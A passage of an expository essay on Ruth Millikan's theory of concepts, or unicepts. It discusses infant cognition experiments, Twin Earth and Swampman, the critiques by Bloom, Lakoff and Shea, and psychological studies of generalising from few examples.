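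Young babies are therefore not blind to properties, as Millikan suggested, though their success depends on the task. Infants still seem to use movement and position to keep track of objects before they use properties and kinds (Cacchione, Schaub and Rakoczy, 2013). The role of names in Xu's experiment also supports Millikan's view that words help children to recognise kinds. But the findings do not show that a ten-month-old thinks the duck has turned into a ball, because a baby who was unsure how many toys were behind the screen would also show no surprise at finding one.

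### Bloom's objection

The psychologist Paul Bloom argued in his commentary that infants do not think about Mama, milk and mice in the same way. Millikan had borrowed a phrase from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who thought that a small child at first recognises only more Mama, more milk and more mouse, and learns to distinguish objects from stuffs by learning grammar. Carey (1994), in *Does learning a language require the child to reconceptualize the world?*, had already rejected Quine's view, citing evidence that even young infants represent separate physical objects.

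Bloom cited several experiments with hidden things. Infants were surprised if a solid pyramid went behind a screen and then vanished. They were not surprised if they had earlier seen someone build the pyramid by piling up smaller objects, or if someone poured sand behind the screen and the sand vanished. In Karen Wynn's 1992 study, five-month-olds saw a screen hide a Mickey Mouse doll on a stage, and then saw a hand put a second doll behind the screen. They looked longer when the screen dropped to reveal one doll or three than when it revealed two. So infants seem to expect a particular number of dolls, not just more of the same stuff.

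Later work on liquids suggests the same. Susan Hespos and colleagues reported in 2009 that five-month-olds who had watched water move in a tilting glass then looked longer at a solid that had appeared identical to the water. In a review of how people distinguish objects from stuffs, Rips and Hespos (2015) propose that adults think of an object as something that physical forces have shaped from its matter.

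Bloom also thought that individuals and kinds need different treatment. If there is a mouse in the car, there may be another in the bathroom, but if Mama has just driven away, the woman in the bathroom is someone else, however alike they look. A newly hatched duckling has to stay with one particular duck, and a predator that kept switching between animals in a herd would tire before its prey did.

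Millikan replied that she had never meant to suggest that babies confuse people with stuffs, and that she should have written "Mama again" instead of "more Mama". A child can tell dogs from cats although its concepts of them have the same structure, and it may tell Mama from milk in the same way. She accepted that the child follows Mama and milk by different methods and expects different things to carry over. For example, a child may have separate concepts of Mama and of women, even though every encounter with Mama is also an encounter with a woman. The shared structure is only some way to recognise the substance and some grasp of what will carry over.

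This reply protects her theory by weakening the claim. Any concept that serves the purpose she describes must have these two parts, so no experiment on infants could show that concepts of individuals and kinds lack a common structure in this sense. Bloom's evidence does count against the stronger suggestion that infants start with a single way of thinking about all substances. Another commentator, Pascal Boyer, doubted that there was any general tracking ability. He cited a study in which researchers asked preschoolers about a thing whose parts had all been replaced one by one. Many thought it was still the same thing if it seemed to be alive, but not if it was an artefact. Millikan can accept separate mechanisms for people, animals and artefacts, because her account is about what the mechanisms are for, not how many there are.

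Her account also changes what the infant experiments need to test. Fei Xu, who had run the experiment with the duck and the ball, made this point in a commentary with Joshua Tenenbaum and Cristina Sorrentino. They thought Xu's experiment was too strict a test of whether a baby has a concept of ducks, since the baby might recognise them without being able to count them, as adults recognise milk. But they thought another common test was too weak. At three or four months, babies who have seen several pictures of horses prefer to look at a cat than at another horse. This shows that they can see the difference, but not that they would use what they learned from one horse when they met the next.

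Jean Mandler and Laraine McDonough came closer to testing this in 1996. They showed fourteen-month-olds a toy dog drinking from a cup, then gave them other toys. The children made other animals drink, including unfamiliar ones, but usually not vehicles, so they had extended what they saw a dog do to animals in general and not just to other dogs. In her commentary, Mandler concluded that an infant's first concepts are of broad groups such as animals and vehicles, and that because animals look so different from one another, the infant must group them by a description, such as things that move by themselves. Millikan replied that "animal" is mainly a substance template, and that infants may respond to animals as such without collecting knowledge about them. The drinking study is some evidence that infants do collect such knowledge, since the children generalised across animals. But it does not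 show that they relied on a description, because they might have recognised how animals move without having any thought of movement.

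## What a child means by "kitty"

The linguist George Lakoff wrote in 1987 that two-year-olds commonly use "kitty" for lions and tigers as well as cats, and he concluded that their categories differ from those of adults. If he is right, a child who points at a lion and says "kitty" is not mistaken, because the child's word covers more animals than the adult's does. Millikan asks how Lakoff could know this, since the child may instead think that lions are house cats grown very big. In that case the child means the same by "kitty" as adults do, and is wrong about the lion.

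Millikan's mother made a mistake of this sort when she was three. Her father came home one night without his beard, and she insisted he was Uncle Albert. It would be odd to conclude that she used "Uncle Albert" as a name for both men. She was wrong by her own standards as well as those of the adults around her.

What a child has learned from one cat depends on which of the two readings of "kitty" is correct. Suppose the child has stroked the neighbour's cat and now believes that kitties like being stroked. If "kitty" covers only house cats, this is a fairly good generalisation, and the child's mistake is applying it to a lion. If "kitty" also covers lions, the child has classified the lion correctly, but the generalisation is bad.

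### Abilities and dispositions

Lakoff's reading fits the view that a concept covers whatever its owner would apply it to, which Millikan found throughout the psychology of the time. The psychologists Ward and Becker, for example, wrote in 1992 that the structure of a category can mean the set of things the learner considers its members. On a related view, the properties people use to classify things fix the meanings of their words. *Thoughts of Real Kinds* points out that two people who recognise humans by different properties would then mean different things by "human", even if they applied the word to the same creatures.

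If a concept covered whatever its owner would apply it to, nobody could misapply a concept. The usual fix is to count only what people would apply it to in normal conditions, such as good light. Millikan replies that the normal conditions for seeing the shape of a mountain differ from those for seeing the shape of a flea, and that tea tasters have to prepare themselves before they taste. If "normal" just means that the person gets the answer right, the fix is circular. If someone can define normal conditions without circularity, the definition should work as well for recognising cats as for recognising shapes.

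Millikan instead treats a concept as an ability, and she denies that an ability is a disposition. A disposition is what a thing would do in given circumstances. Someone halfway through learning to ride a bicycle is disposed to wobble for ten metres and fall off. We would say that this person has partly learned to cycle, rather than that they have mastered a skill of wobbling and falling which they will later replace with a different one. Millikan thinks that a child who calls a lion "kitty" has, in the same way, partly learned to recognise cats.

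The comparison has a weakness: everyone already knows what the cyclist is trying to do, but saying that the child has partly learned to recognise house cats assumes that house cats are the target. Lakoff could reply that the child has fully learned to recognise the cat family. The biologist Michael Ghiselin made a similar point in his commentary on Millikan's 1998 article. He wrote that a zoologist would be delighted with a child who put the tiger in the right family, and that adults also use "cat" for big cats. He concluded that the philosopher was confused, not the child.

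Another commentator, Colin Allen, asked what evidence could decide such a case. Young vervet monkeys give the "eagle" alarm call when many things move overhead, including falling leaves. By adulthood, they give it only for the birds of prey that hunt vervets. They may have become better at recognising the same thing, or the call's meaning may have changed, but their behaviour would be the same either way. Millikan therefore needs something besides present behaviour to determine what an ability is an ability to do.

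### The duckling and its mother

Carol Slater, a psychologist, asked Millikan what this could be, since Millikan had ruled out the thinker's intentions. Millikan answered that it is the biological function of the inborn mechanisms that develop our concepts. She thinks a concept's function, like an eye's, does not depend on what its owner intends. Papineau and Shea explain that if a mental mechanism exists today because earlier dispositions to recognise a certain thing were useful, then the mechanism's function is to recognise that thing. A person can have an "ability" in this technical sense without currently being able to recognise the thing.

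This answers Allen's question in principle. If young vervets evolved to develop calls for particular predators, then a call at a falling leaf is an immature signal for those predators. The evidence would come from the history of the species as well as the behaviour of the young monkey.

No one inherits a mechanism for recognising the neighbour's cat, though, so Millikan has to explain how a newly learned ability can have a function. She starts with the chameleon, whose skin has the function of matching whatever the animal is sitting on. When a chameleon sits on a brown branch, its skin acquires the more specific function of turning that shade of brown, even if no chameleon has ever been that shade before. The general function and the chameleon's surroundings together determine the specific one.

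Imprinting works the same way in Bar-On's summary of Millikan's 2017 book. A newly hatched duckling follows the first moving thing it sees, which is nearly always its mother. Ducklings inherited this mechanism because it kept earlier ducklings close to their mothers. The mechanism's function is therefore to build a unitracker, a mechanism for recognising one thing as the same, for whichever duck is the duckling's mother. If the mother is called Samantha, the unitracker's function is to track Samantha, although she played no part in the evolution of imprinting. A duckling that later follows a similar duck has made a mistake, because its unitracker is for following only its mother, even though it is disposed to follow either duck.

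According to Millikan, a unicept, the mental element that links what a person knows about one thing, refers to whatever its unitracker has the function of tracking. Papineau and Shea apply this rule to faces. Natural selection shaped the mechanism by which people learn to recognise faces. When this mechanism enables someone to recognise a new acquaintance, the new ability has the function of recognising the acquaintance's face, even though no ancestor ever saw it.

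The rule sometimes gives two answers, as when the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz got newly hatched goslings to imprint on his boots. Their unitrackers had the function of tracking their mother, but also of tracking the first moving thing they saw, which is normally her. Millikan calls the second a proxy function. Similarly, a rat's liking for sweet things leads it to calories, but saccharin satisfies the liking without supplying any. In the goslings' case, the two functions led to different things, their mother and the boots, so Millikan says the target of their unitrackers was equivocal.

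A child's unitracker for kitties also has two functions, to track whatever first set it up and to keep tracking whatever it has collected information about. If the neighbour's cat set it up, and everything the child has stored came from house cats, then both functions are to track house cats. A child who then calls a lion "kitty" on a first visit to the zoo is mistaken, as Millikan said. But the child may later store facts about lions along with what adults say about kitties, which is mostly about house cats. In her reply to Ghiselin, Millikan therefore said that the child's concept was equivocal between house cats and the whole cat family.

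So Lakoff's reading may become partly right as the child learns more about lions. Millikan does not think there is an exact moment when this happens. Biologists do not ask how malformed a heart must be before it stops being a heart, and she considers it equally useless to insist on a single referent for a badly confused concept.

Two other commentators, Alison Gopnik and Jürgen Schröder, doubted that any of this matters to psychologists, whose task is to explain what people do. They were right that we need only a child's dispositions to predict which animals the child will call "kitty". But we also want to know when the child has made a mistake, and why what the child learned from one cat works for the next. We can't work out either from dispositions alone, because a child's disposition to call a lion "kitty" is just as real as the disposition to call a cat "kitty".

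### Twin Earth and Swampman

Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth is an imaginary planet exactly like ours, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is XYZ, a different compound from H₂O that looks and tastes the same. Oscar, who lives on Earth and knows no chemistry, would call either liquid "water". On Millikan's account, his concept covers only H₂O, because all the encounters that shaped his unitracker were with H₂O. If he woke up on Twin Earth and said there was water in his glass, he would be wrong. If his dispositions fixed what he was thinking about, his concept would cover both liquids, and he would be right.

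If Oscar stays there for years, more and more of what he knows about "water" comes from XYZ, and his unicept becomes equivocal. Philosophers call this slow switching. Oscar is then like a carver who thinks jade is one mineral. He may learn something from XYZ that is false of H₂O, and he couldn't detect the mistake from the look or taste of the liquid.

Millikan gives conceptions no role in fixing reference. Even if everything Oscar believed about water were false, his thoughts would still be about water, as long as he had been collecting information about it. Papineau and Shea contrast this with a more moderate view, on which Oscar's conception of water mostly determines what his thoughts refer to, and the world settles only what his conception leaves open.

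Two commentators, Bradley Franks and Nick Braisby, objected that ordinary speakers do not use words the way Putnam says they do. In 1996, Braisby and colleagues had asked people about imaginary cases like Putnam's and found that their use of words did not fit the idea that a hidden essence determines what a word applies to. Millikan answered that her view had never relied on imaginary cases. In the 2017 book she goes further and holds that what we would say about merely possible situations cannot reveal what our words refer to. So although Twin Earth illustrates her theory, she cannot use our intuitions about it as evidence.

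The same is true of Swampman, whom the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and, by chance, turns it into an exact physical copy of Davidson. We would call Swampman "human", and most of what we expected of him would come true, though only by luck, as with the tiger that lightning assembled. On Millikan's view, as Bar-On reports it, our concept still does not cover him, because he is neither one of the people from whom we learned about humans nor connected with them.

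Millikan's theory also implies that Swampman has no thoughts about anything at first. His brain contains copies of Davidson's unitrackers, but natural selection and learning did not produce them, so they have no functions. This is hard to accept, because if a cat mewed at him, Swampman would open a tin of cat food, and the obvious explanation is that he thought the cat was hungry. Millikan replies that we beg the question if we insist that he must have beliefs like ours because he behaves as we do and may feel the same inside. Her reply is logically fair, but the result is just as strange. Someone who can't accept it could keep her account of concepts, as she allows, and look for a theory of functions that does not depend on history.

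### Kermit, frogs and animals

A house cat is also a feline, a mammal and an animal. A child who meets one meets all of these at once, so the encounter alone does not determine which of them the child is learning about. Papineau and Shea show that this difficulty would remain even if the groups had the same members. If Microsoft Word were the only word-processing program in the world, the concepts of Microsoft Word and of a word-processing program could still refer to different things, because different properties would carry over in each case, and for different reasons.

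On Millikan's view, whether the student who dissects Kermit learns about Kermit or about frogs depends on where the student later applies the results. This account works well for a student who has already met several frogs, since applying earlier results to them has helped shape the student's concept.

It works less well after a single encounter, because a student who dissects one frog and goes home has not yet applied the results to anything. Millikan can't appeal to what the student would do with the next frog, because that is a disposition, and she has denied that dispositions fix reference. She also can't wait to see what the learner does next. If she did, a child who stroked one cat and then tried to stroke a lion would turn out to have been learning about felines all along. The child would have made no mistake about the lion, and Lakoff would have been right.

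Millikan's theory can also appeal to what a learner already knows and to words the learner may have heard. A student who knows that animals of one species have the same organs already has a template for learning about frogs. Millikan holds that people keep using a name because it carries information about one real thing, so a teacher who says "this is a frog" connects the student's unicept with what other speakers have learned about frogs. In the same way, an adult who says "kitty" gives the child a link to house cats that seeing the animal alone would not.

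Without a template or a word, a unicept's reference may not be settled. In the 1998 article, Millikan says that a concept is equivocal if it is indefinite which of several nested groups was mainly responsible for its information. A unicept that began with one frog could therefore be equivocal between Kermit, frogs and amphibians. She can accept this, but then one encounter with a cat can leave it open whether the child's new belief about "kitties" is true, since it may be true of house cats and false of lions.

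A more experienced learner can learn at several levels at once. Kermit's missing toe is a fact about Kermit, his three-chambered heart is typical of frogs, and his backbone is common to all vertebrates. A student with separate unicepts for Kermit, frogs and vertebrates can store each fact under the right one after a single dissection, while a two-year-old who has only "kitty" has to store all these kinds of facts under it.

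### Equivocal, redundant and empty unicepts

A unicept is equivocal when a person has merged information about two or more things. Someone who takes twins for one man has an equivocal unicept, and so did physicists before they distinguished weight from mass. The person then applies what is true of one thing to the other. Suppose a child has met eight house cats, which all purred, and two lions, which only roared. If the child stores these encounters together, he will expect eight kitties in ten to purr. He will be too doubtful that the next house cat will purr and far too confident that the next lion will. More encounters in the same proportion would not correct either error.

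Redundancy is the opposite fault. A person has a redundant unicept when they store information about one thing in two places, as people did when they took Venus for two bodies, the morning star and the evening star. They can't combine what they know, though the redundancy doesn't produce false generalisations. A birdwatcher, for example, might know one species by its song and also by its plumage, without realising that both belong to the same bird. Suppose the birdwatcher has seen it nest in hedges 20 times under each description, and never anywhere else. Someone who started out expecting species to vary in where they nest (*a* = 10 in the formula from the discussion of ether) would be about 83 per cent confident after 40 such cases that the next nest would be in a hedge. With the cases split evenly between two unicepts, the birdwatcher is only 75 per cent confident.

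Redundancy can also lead a person to contradict themselves without being irrational. Someone who doesn't know that Cicero and Tully are the same man may believe that Cicero was bald and Tully was not. Saul Kripke thought such cases posed a puzzle about belief. Millikan disagrees, because the person has two unicepts and cannot tell by introspection that both refer to the same man.

An empty unicept has no referent, so there is nothing for its generalisations to be true of. Bar-On's examples include Santa Claus and caloric, the fluid scientists once thought heat was made of. Another is Vulcan, a planet nineteenth-century astronomers believed orbited closer to the Sun than Mercury. Observers reported seeing it several times, but some had probably seen sunspots, so no sighting could be a guide to the next. Empty unicepts can still help explain behaviour. A child may leave out a mince pie for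 Santa Claus and expect him to like it because he liked last year's.

Caloric is a doubtful example of an empty unicept by Millikan's own rule. Scientists who believed in it measured how much heat different materials absorb, and many of their results are still correct. If a unicept refers to whatever it has been collecting information about, theirs may have referred to heat, even though their theory of heat was false. Millikan also holds that a scientific term can keep its reference through radical changes of theory. So her account needs a way to distinguish an empty unicept from a very mistaken conception of something real. The success of the thinker's generalisations seems a better test than the truth of the theory.

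### Coherence checks and the exchange with Shea

Millikan thinks the mind tests its unicepts by checking for contradictions, since nobody can compare a unicept directly with the world to see whether it is equivocal, redundant or empty. If someone identifies the same man in two ways and gets answers that can't both be true, something has gone wrong. A person who has confused twins may see "him" clean-shaven at breakfast and with a full beard at dinner. No man grows a full beard in a day, so there may be two men. When many ways of recognising a thing keep giving consistent answers, the person has some reason to think they all lead to one real thing.

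These checks require a mind that can represent a property as excluding others, so that having a beard rules out being clean-shaven. A person only has to compare their answers to the same question, not all their beliefs. On Millikan's account, people develop and adjust their unitrackers so that these answers agree. Agreement is a proxy for tracking one real thing, as sweetness is a proxy for calories, and both proxies can mislead.

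In September 2025, in the first of a series of posts about her work on the Brains Blog, Millikan argues that a child learns about 40,000 words in fourteen years, and that adults cannot have silently passed on 40,000 definitions when neither they nor the child knows how they did it. She concludes that unicepts play much of the role philosophers have given to concepts, and that a unicept refers to whatever it has been used to collect information about.

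In *Commentary on Ruth Millikan's 'Unicepts'*, Shea says a key question is whether Millikan can defend this claim about reference. He finds it plausible that the mind checks for coherence as she supposes, but says psychologists have done little to investigate this. He also doubts that such checks could make reference determinate enough. The existence of real kinds helps, because no similar kind fits a roughly accurate unicept of cats as well as cats do. But people can also think about a short-lived musical genre or a particular shade of colour, where there may be no clump of properties to determine what the thought refers to.

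The cases of Oscar and the child support this doubt. H₂O and XYZ would pass all of Oscar's everyday checks, so he could not discover through coherence that he had merged two liquids. A child who has heard that kitties are small and then sees a lion could restore coherence by deciding that some kitties grow very big. Millikan can reply that the unitracker's history, not coherence, fixes its function. That helps with Oscar on his first day, but the history after one encounter may leave the level open, as it did with Kermit.

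Shea suggests that Millikan could rely instead on the mechanisms that set targets for unicepts, such as imprinting. But he warns that this may bring back some descriptivism, the view that a thought refers to whatever fits a description the thinker associates with it. In imprinting, the duckling's target is whatever fits the description "my mother".

The duckling's case has a good answer. "My mother" is our description of what imprinting is for, and the duckling need not think this, just as a chameleon need not think about colours. The student with the frog is a harder case for Millikan. Templates belong to what she calls a conception, and she says conceptions have no part in fixing reference. But if the student's template makes the new unicept refer to frogs and not to Kermit, then part of the student's conception does help fix reference. She could say that a template only helps determine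 which target the learning mechanism has the function of finding, but this would give the thinker's knowledge at least an indirect role.

In *Reply to Nick Shea*, Millikan answers that colours are properties, not real kinds, and that a musical genre is a real kind. Compositions in a genre share many properties, partly because some musical features go well together and partly because composers learn from one another. This answer is convincing for genres, even short-lived ones, as long as composers copied one another enough to make their compositions alike.

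The remark about colours sets them aside without explaining how someone's unicept comes to refer to one shade rather than the next one on the chart. According to Bar-On, Millikan says in her 2017 book that human colour perception provides fixed points for the basic colour words. That may explain how people can share a reference for "red", but there are far more shades than basic colours, so most have no fixed point of their own.

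In her reply, Millikan also imagines two men, Bing and Bang. Bing has met Tweedledee, Bang has met Tweedledee's double, Tweedledum, and they remember exactly the same things about the men they met. Their unicepts still have different referents, because the information came from different people. Millikan is restating her view that the source of information fixes reference, but the source is clear in both cases. She does not address Shea's questions about whether coherence checks exist, whether they can make reference determinate, or whether setting targets brings descriptions back in.

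Shea and Millikan also disagree about what to call the subject. Shea thinks Millikan has given a better account of concepts, and adds that by her own theory "unicept" and "concept" probably refer to the same thing. Millikan replies that she is writing about something else and does not want to replace concepts, though a paragraph of her opening post begins by asking why we should replace them.

### Separating what one has merged

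Papineau and Shea raised a different set of problems in their 2002 review essay, about what happens when a person decides that two things are one. For Millikan, someone who learns that the morning star is the evening star merges two mental files rather than adding a new belief, and from then on uses everything in them together.

The merging has to show in how the person uses the information. In one of Millikan's examples, a philosophy professor called Zak has lost part of his memory after a stroke. He sees the same doctor every morning, reads the name tag and says, "Hello, Dr. Helm." He may think of the doctor in exactly the same way each time. But Zak never remembers having met him, so he can't use what he learned one day to understand the next. Millikan concludes that Zak lacks the ability to reidentify Dr. Helm.

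Papineau and Shea first ask how this account handles reports of what people believe. The actor Cary Grant was born Archie Leach. If we hear that Jim doesn't know Cary Grant is Archie Leach, we understand the report even if we know nothing else about Jim. Millikan can say that Jim has two unicepts for one man. But we also seem to rely on a shared convention, by which "Cary Grant" suggests the film star and "Archie Leach" the poor boy from Bristol. Papineau and Shea think Millikan can accept such conventions, because the conventions would not determine whom the names refer to.

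Papineau and Shea's more serious objection is about doubt. Suppose someone has believed for years that Cary Grant is Archie Leach, and then glimpses a magazine article that suggests Archie Leach was really Clark Gable. The person can easily wonder whether this is true, but if the two files have become one, there should be no separate file on Archie Leach left to wonder about. Millikan answers that the person has to work out again which pieces of information belong together, and she doubts that this is usually possible. Papineau and Shea reply that people often doubt identities they have accepted without doing this, as when a witness begins to wonder whether Jim really was the man who robbed the shop.

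They suggest several repairs to Millikan's account. The mind may keep some files apart because they are in different formats, such as what a circle looks like and its geometrical definition. People may know that others think of Cary Grant and Archie Leach as two men, and wonder whether they should too. In some cases, one side of the identity may be a description, such as "the man who robbed the shop", rather than a unicept. Or people may rarely merge files completely, and instead treat two things as one for some purposes while keeping the means to separate them.

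Papineau and Shea admit that the last repair would make Millikan's account less interesting, since it implies that the mind rarely does what she describes. But it would be useful to a learner who has met only a few things and may have sorted them wrongly. A child who discovers that lions are not kitties has to decide which beliefs about kitties to keep. This is easy if the child remembers that the animal at the zoo roared and the one next door purred. But a child who remembers only the general belief that kitties eat meat, and not which animal it came from, may have to see the neighbour's cat eat again to find out whether it is true of house cats.

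## Experiments on generalising from one or a few examples

Mill asked why one instance is sometimes enough to establish a general truth, when in other cases a vast number of agreeing instances establish almost nothing. Millikan's account suggests that a learner who meets one member of an unfamiliar group should generalise freely about the determinables that stay constant in groups of that sort, and cautiously about the rest. Psychologists have tested whether people do this, and rats have been similarly selective in related experiments.

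### One bird, one tribesman and one element

In *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983) asked 46 University of Michigan students to imagine exploring a little-known Pacific island. The students read about a new bird, the shreeble, which was blue and nested in a eucalyptus tree. They also read about a man of the Barratos tribe, who was brown-skinned and obese, and a rare element, floridium, which burned with a green flame and conducted electricity. Some students read about one case of each, and others about three or twenty, all alike. For each property, the students estimated what percentage of the shreebles, Barratos men or floridium on the island would share it.

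When students read about a single sample of floridium, they most often estimated that all floridium would burn green and conduct electricity. They also most often estimated that all Barratos men were brown-skinned after reading about just one who was. They gave lower estimates for blue shreebles and obese men, even after reading about twenty of them. Extra cases clearly raised the estimates only for obesity, since the small rise for shreeble colour could have been due to chance. Kemp and colleagues later built their simulation of tribes around the same contrast between skin colour and obesity.

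Thirty-one students justified their answer about floridium's conductivity by saying that an element is uniform in that respect, and 31 justified their answer about obesity by saying that people in a tribe vary. Students who disagreed about how uniform a group was also gave different estimates. The six who thought that a bird species has one colour expected, on average, 95 per cent of shreebles to be blue, while the 22 who thought colour varies expected 75 per cent.

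These reasons closely resemble Millikan's substance templates, though the students had probably learned many of them at school. The experiment shows that people use templates, but not how they acquire them. It also cannot show that the templates are correct, because floridium does not exist. Nisbett and colleagues suggest that either all samples of an element conduct electricity or none do, but graphite and diamond are both carbon, and only graphite conducts. A student who was certain about floridium after one sample was therefore a little too confident, for the same reason as a chemist who measures one form of sulphur and generalises to all of them.

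### A shark that looks like a dolphin

Four-year-olds know no chemistry and little biology, so testing them is a better way to find out whether people need science lessons to generalise in this way. In *Categories and induction in young children*, Gelman and Markman (1986) showed them pictures in sets of three. One set showed a tropical fish, a dolphin, and a shark that looked much more like the dolphin than the tropical fish. The experimenter called the tropical fish and the shark "fish" and the dolphin a "dolphin". She told the child that the tropical fish stays underwater to breathe and that the dolphin comes up for air, and then asked how the shark breathes.

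Across twenty such sets, which included gold and pearls as well as animals, 19 children gave the answer that matched the name 68 per cent of the time. Other children who heard only the final question did no better than chance, so the 19 had not simply known the answers beforehand. When the name and the appearance pointed to the same answer, children chose it 88 per cent of the time, so appearances had some influence. Twenty Stanford undergraduates, who answered harder questions, went by the name 86 per cent of the time. Gelman and Markman (1987), in *Young Children's Inductions from Natural Kinds*, extended the work to three-year-olds.

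Children were less consistent about properties that depend on how a thing looks, such as its weight. Asked whether the shark weighed 20 pounds like the tropical fish or 100 pounds like the dolphin, they should have gone by appearance and ignored the name. Of 20 children who answered questions of this sort, four reliably went by appearance, four reliably went by the name, and 12 showed no clear pattern. Four-year-olds seem to have begun to learn which properties carry over, but they still make mistakes that an adult would not.

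These percentages show which of two animals children consider the better guide to a third, but not how far they would trust a single encounter. A child who thought two fish were only slightly more likely to breathe alike than a fish and a dolphin would choose the same answer as a child who was certain.

Gelman and Markman tested whether the children were just matching words by giving the two members of a kind different names, such as "rabbit" and "bunny". Children still went by kind 63 per cent of the time. For comparison, other children chose a coloured dot for the third picture, a decision for which kinds are irrelevant. They went by kind 57 per cent of the time, which could have been chance. Gelman and Markman conclude that children distinguish real inferences from arbitrary choices. The gap between 63 and 57 per cent is small, but there is better support for their conclusion in the fact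 that a quarter of the children who chose dots mostly went by appearance, compared with 6 per cent of those who made real inferences.

Vladimir Sloutsky, Heidi Kloos and Anna Fisher challenged this interpretation in 2007. They taught four- and five-year-olds to sort invented creatures into two groups by comparing each creature's number of fingers with its number of buttons. The children learned the rule, but when they had to guess which creatures shared a hidden property, they went by overall appearance. The psychologists took this as evidence that young children generalise by similarity.

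Millikan can reasonably reply that creatures with more fingers than buttons seem a clear example of a nominal class, and that the children had no reason to think its members were alike in anything else. With "fish", they could rely on adults' having kept the word because it carries information about something real. But this reliance on adults also meant that the shark experiment demanded little of the children. The adult had already sorted the animals, so the children did not have to reidentify anything themselves. Gelman and Markman accept that forming a category is harder than using one that an adult has supplied.

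They also mention that preschoolers do not consistently treat artefacts differently from natural kinds when they generalise. On Millikan's account, this is a much less serious mistake than it would be if only natural kinds supported induction, because people can learn about chairs from a few chairs, even if there is less to learn than about a natural kind.

### One Dalmatian or three

In the shark experiment, the child knew which group the new fact was about. A child who hears a new word for one animal may not know which group the word names, just as a student who has dissected one frog may not know whether the findings apply to that frog, all frogs or all amphibians. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, tested whether two more examples help learners work out which group a word names.

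Twenty-two students at MIT and Stanford helped a puppet, Mr. Frog, who spoke a different language. They saw one or three pictures of what he called a "fep", and then chose the other feps from 24 pictures. If the example was a Dalmatian, the 24 pictures included two more Dalmatians, two other dogs, four other animals, and 16 vegetables and vehicles. The students did the same with examples of peppers and trucks. Xu and Tenenbaum then ran two similar experiments with toys, each with 36 children aged three and four. The table gives the percentage of matching items that the adults and the second group of children accepted, averaged over animals, vegetables and vehicles but described in terms of dogs. (The children saw terriers instead of Dalmatians.)

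| Examples of a "fep" | Adults: other dogs | Adults: other animals | Children: other dogs | Children: other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Dalmatian | 76 | 9 | 40 | 17 |
| Three Dalmatians | 16 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Three different dogs | 91 | 4 | 75 | 8 |
| Three different animals | 91 | 87 | 88 | 62 |

People were much less willing to call other dogs feps after seeing three Dalmatians than after seeing one. Nothing had ruled the other dogs out, but if "fep" meant dog, it would be a suspicious coincidence for all three examples to be Dalmatians. The children seemed to respond to the number of examples rather than repetitions of the word, because in this experiment those who saw one toy heard its name three times.

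Xu and Tenenbaum express the coincidence mathematically. If someone picks examples at random from everything a word covers, the probability of any particular *n* examples is

(1/size)ⁿ,

where "size" is the number of things the word covers. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that there are ten times as many dogs as Dalmatians, and that a learner starts out thinking "dog" is thirty times as likely a meaning as "Dalmatian". One Dalmatian reduces the odds to 3 to 1, so the learner is 75 per cent confident that "fep" means dog. Three Dalmatians reduce the odds to 30 to 1,000, or about 3 per cent.

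In 2011, John Spencer and colleagues reported that the effect reversed when people saw the three examples one after another, which is how children usually meet things. In *Still Suspicious* (2018), Lewis and Frank ran 12 online experiments with 50 participants each. They reproduced both the original effect and the reversal, but traced the difference to the order of the questions rather than the timing of the pictures. When participants saw one example first and three later, the effect was large even if the pictures appeared in sequence (differences of 1.2 to 1.4 standard deviations). It disappeared or reversed when the three examples came first, probably because participants still had them in mind when they saw the single example.

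Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015) avoided this problem in *Experiments test whether sequential vs. simultaneous presentation (1) or identical exemplars (2)* by using a separate group for each condition. With 511 participants, they found the effect whether the examples appeared together or in sequence, and even when all three were identical.

The effect therefore seems secure, but its explanation is less certain. If learners reason about how someone chose the examples, they should draw a narrower conclusion when a knowledgeable teacher chose them. Lewis and Frank, in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, confirmed this prediction across five experiments, though the effect was smaller than Xu and Tenenbaum had reported. Caplan (2025), in *Word learning as category formation*, questions whether the pattern shows that learners make statistical inferences at all.

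For Millikan, the experiment suggests one way a few encounters could settle what a single encounter leaves open. But the participants decided only what a word covers, and someone who limits "fep" to Dalmatians has not predicted anything about the next Dalmatian. The formula would also apply to red triangles, since a learner who heard three of them called "feps" would doubt that the word covers blue squares. Only the learner's starting assumptions connect the model to real kinds. They favour groups that stand out from their surroundings, which Xu and Tenenbaum justify by saying that such groups are likely to be natural kinds. That is true only if the world contains clumps of the sort Millikan describes.

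### Taste and illness in rats

Rats can learn to avoid a food after a single bout of illness. John Garcia and Robert Koelling showed in 1966 that rats are also selective about what they avoid. Their rats drank flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a noise at each lick. Some then received electric shocks, while others became ill. Garcia (1981) recalls that the shocked rats afterwards avoided bright, noisy water but not sweet water, and that the reverse was true of the rats that had been ill.

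Garcia and Koelling therefore repeated the experiment with food, and *Cues* (Garcia, McGowan and colleagues, 1968) reports the results. Four groups of rats ate pellets with a distinctive size or flavour, followed by either a shock or X-rays that made them ill. Rats that had been made ill ate less when the pellets had the distinctive flavour, but not when they had the distinctive size. Rats that had been shocked ate less when the pellets had the distinctive size, but not the distinctive flavour.

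We would expect this of an animal with a template for food. Two mouthfuls that taste the same often have the same ingredients, so if one was poisonous, the other probably is too. A rat can infer much less about what is in a piece of food from its size. Other species have different templates. In 1971, Hardy Wilcoxon and colleagues gave rats and bobwhite quail a drug that made them ill half an hour after drinking. Both learned in one trial to avoid water with the same flavour. The quail, which find food by sight, also learned to avoid water that was merely the same colour, but the rats, which feed mostly in the dark, did not.

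The experiment also shows that an animal can be willing to generalise even when its conclusion is false. The pellets were harmless and X-rays had made the rats ill, so avoiding the flavour did not protect them. The rats generalised as they would have if the food had been poisonous, and only someone who knew about the X-rays could tell that they were wrong. People make the same mistake. In 1978, Ilene Bernstein gave children with cancer an unusual flavour of ice cream before chemotherapy that upset their stomachs, and they were later less likely to choose it than children in comparison groups.

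Adults may come to dislike a food even when they know it did not make them ill, so the aversion need not be a belief about the food. This makes it hard to say whether a rat has learned anything about a substance in Millikan's sense. Millikan attributes concepts to any animal that collects practical knowledge of stuffs over time, but a rat that just finds a taste disgusting may be closer to the ants that respond to oleic acid. Better evidence of a concept would be that the rat can recognise the same food in other ways and use what it has learned for more than one purpose.

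### Kornblith's defence of small samples

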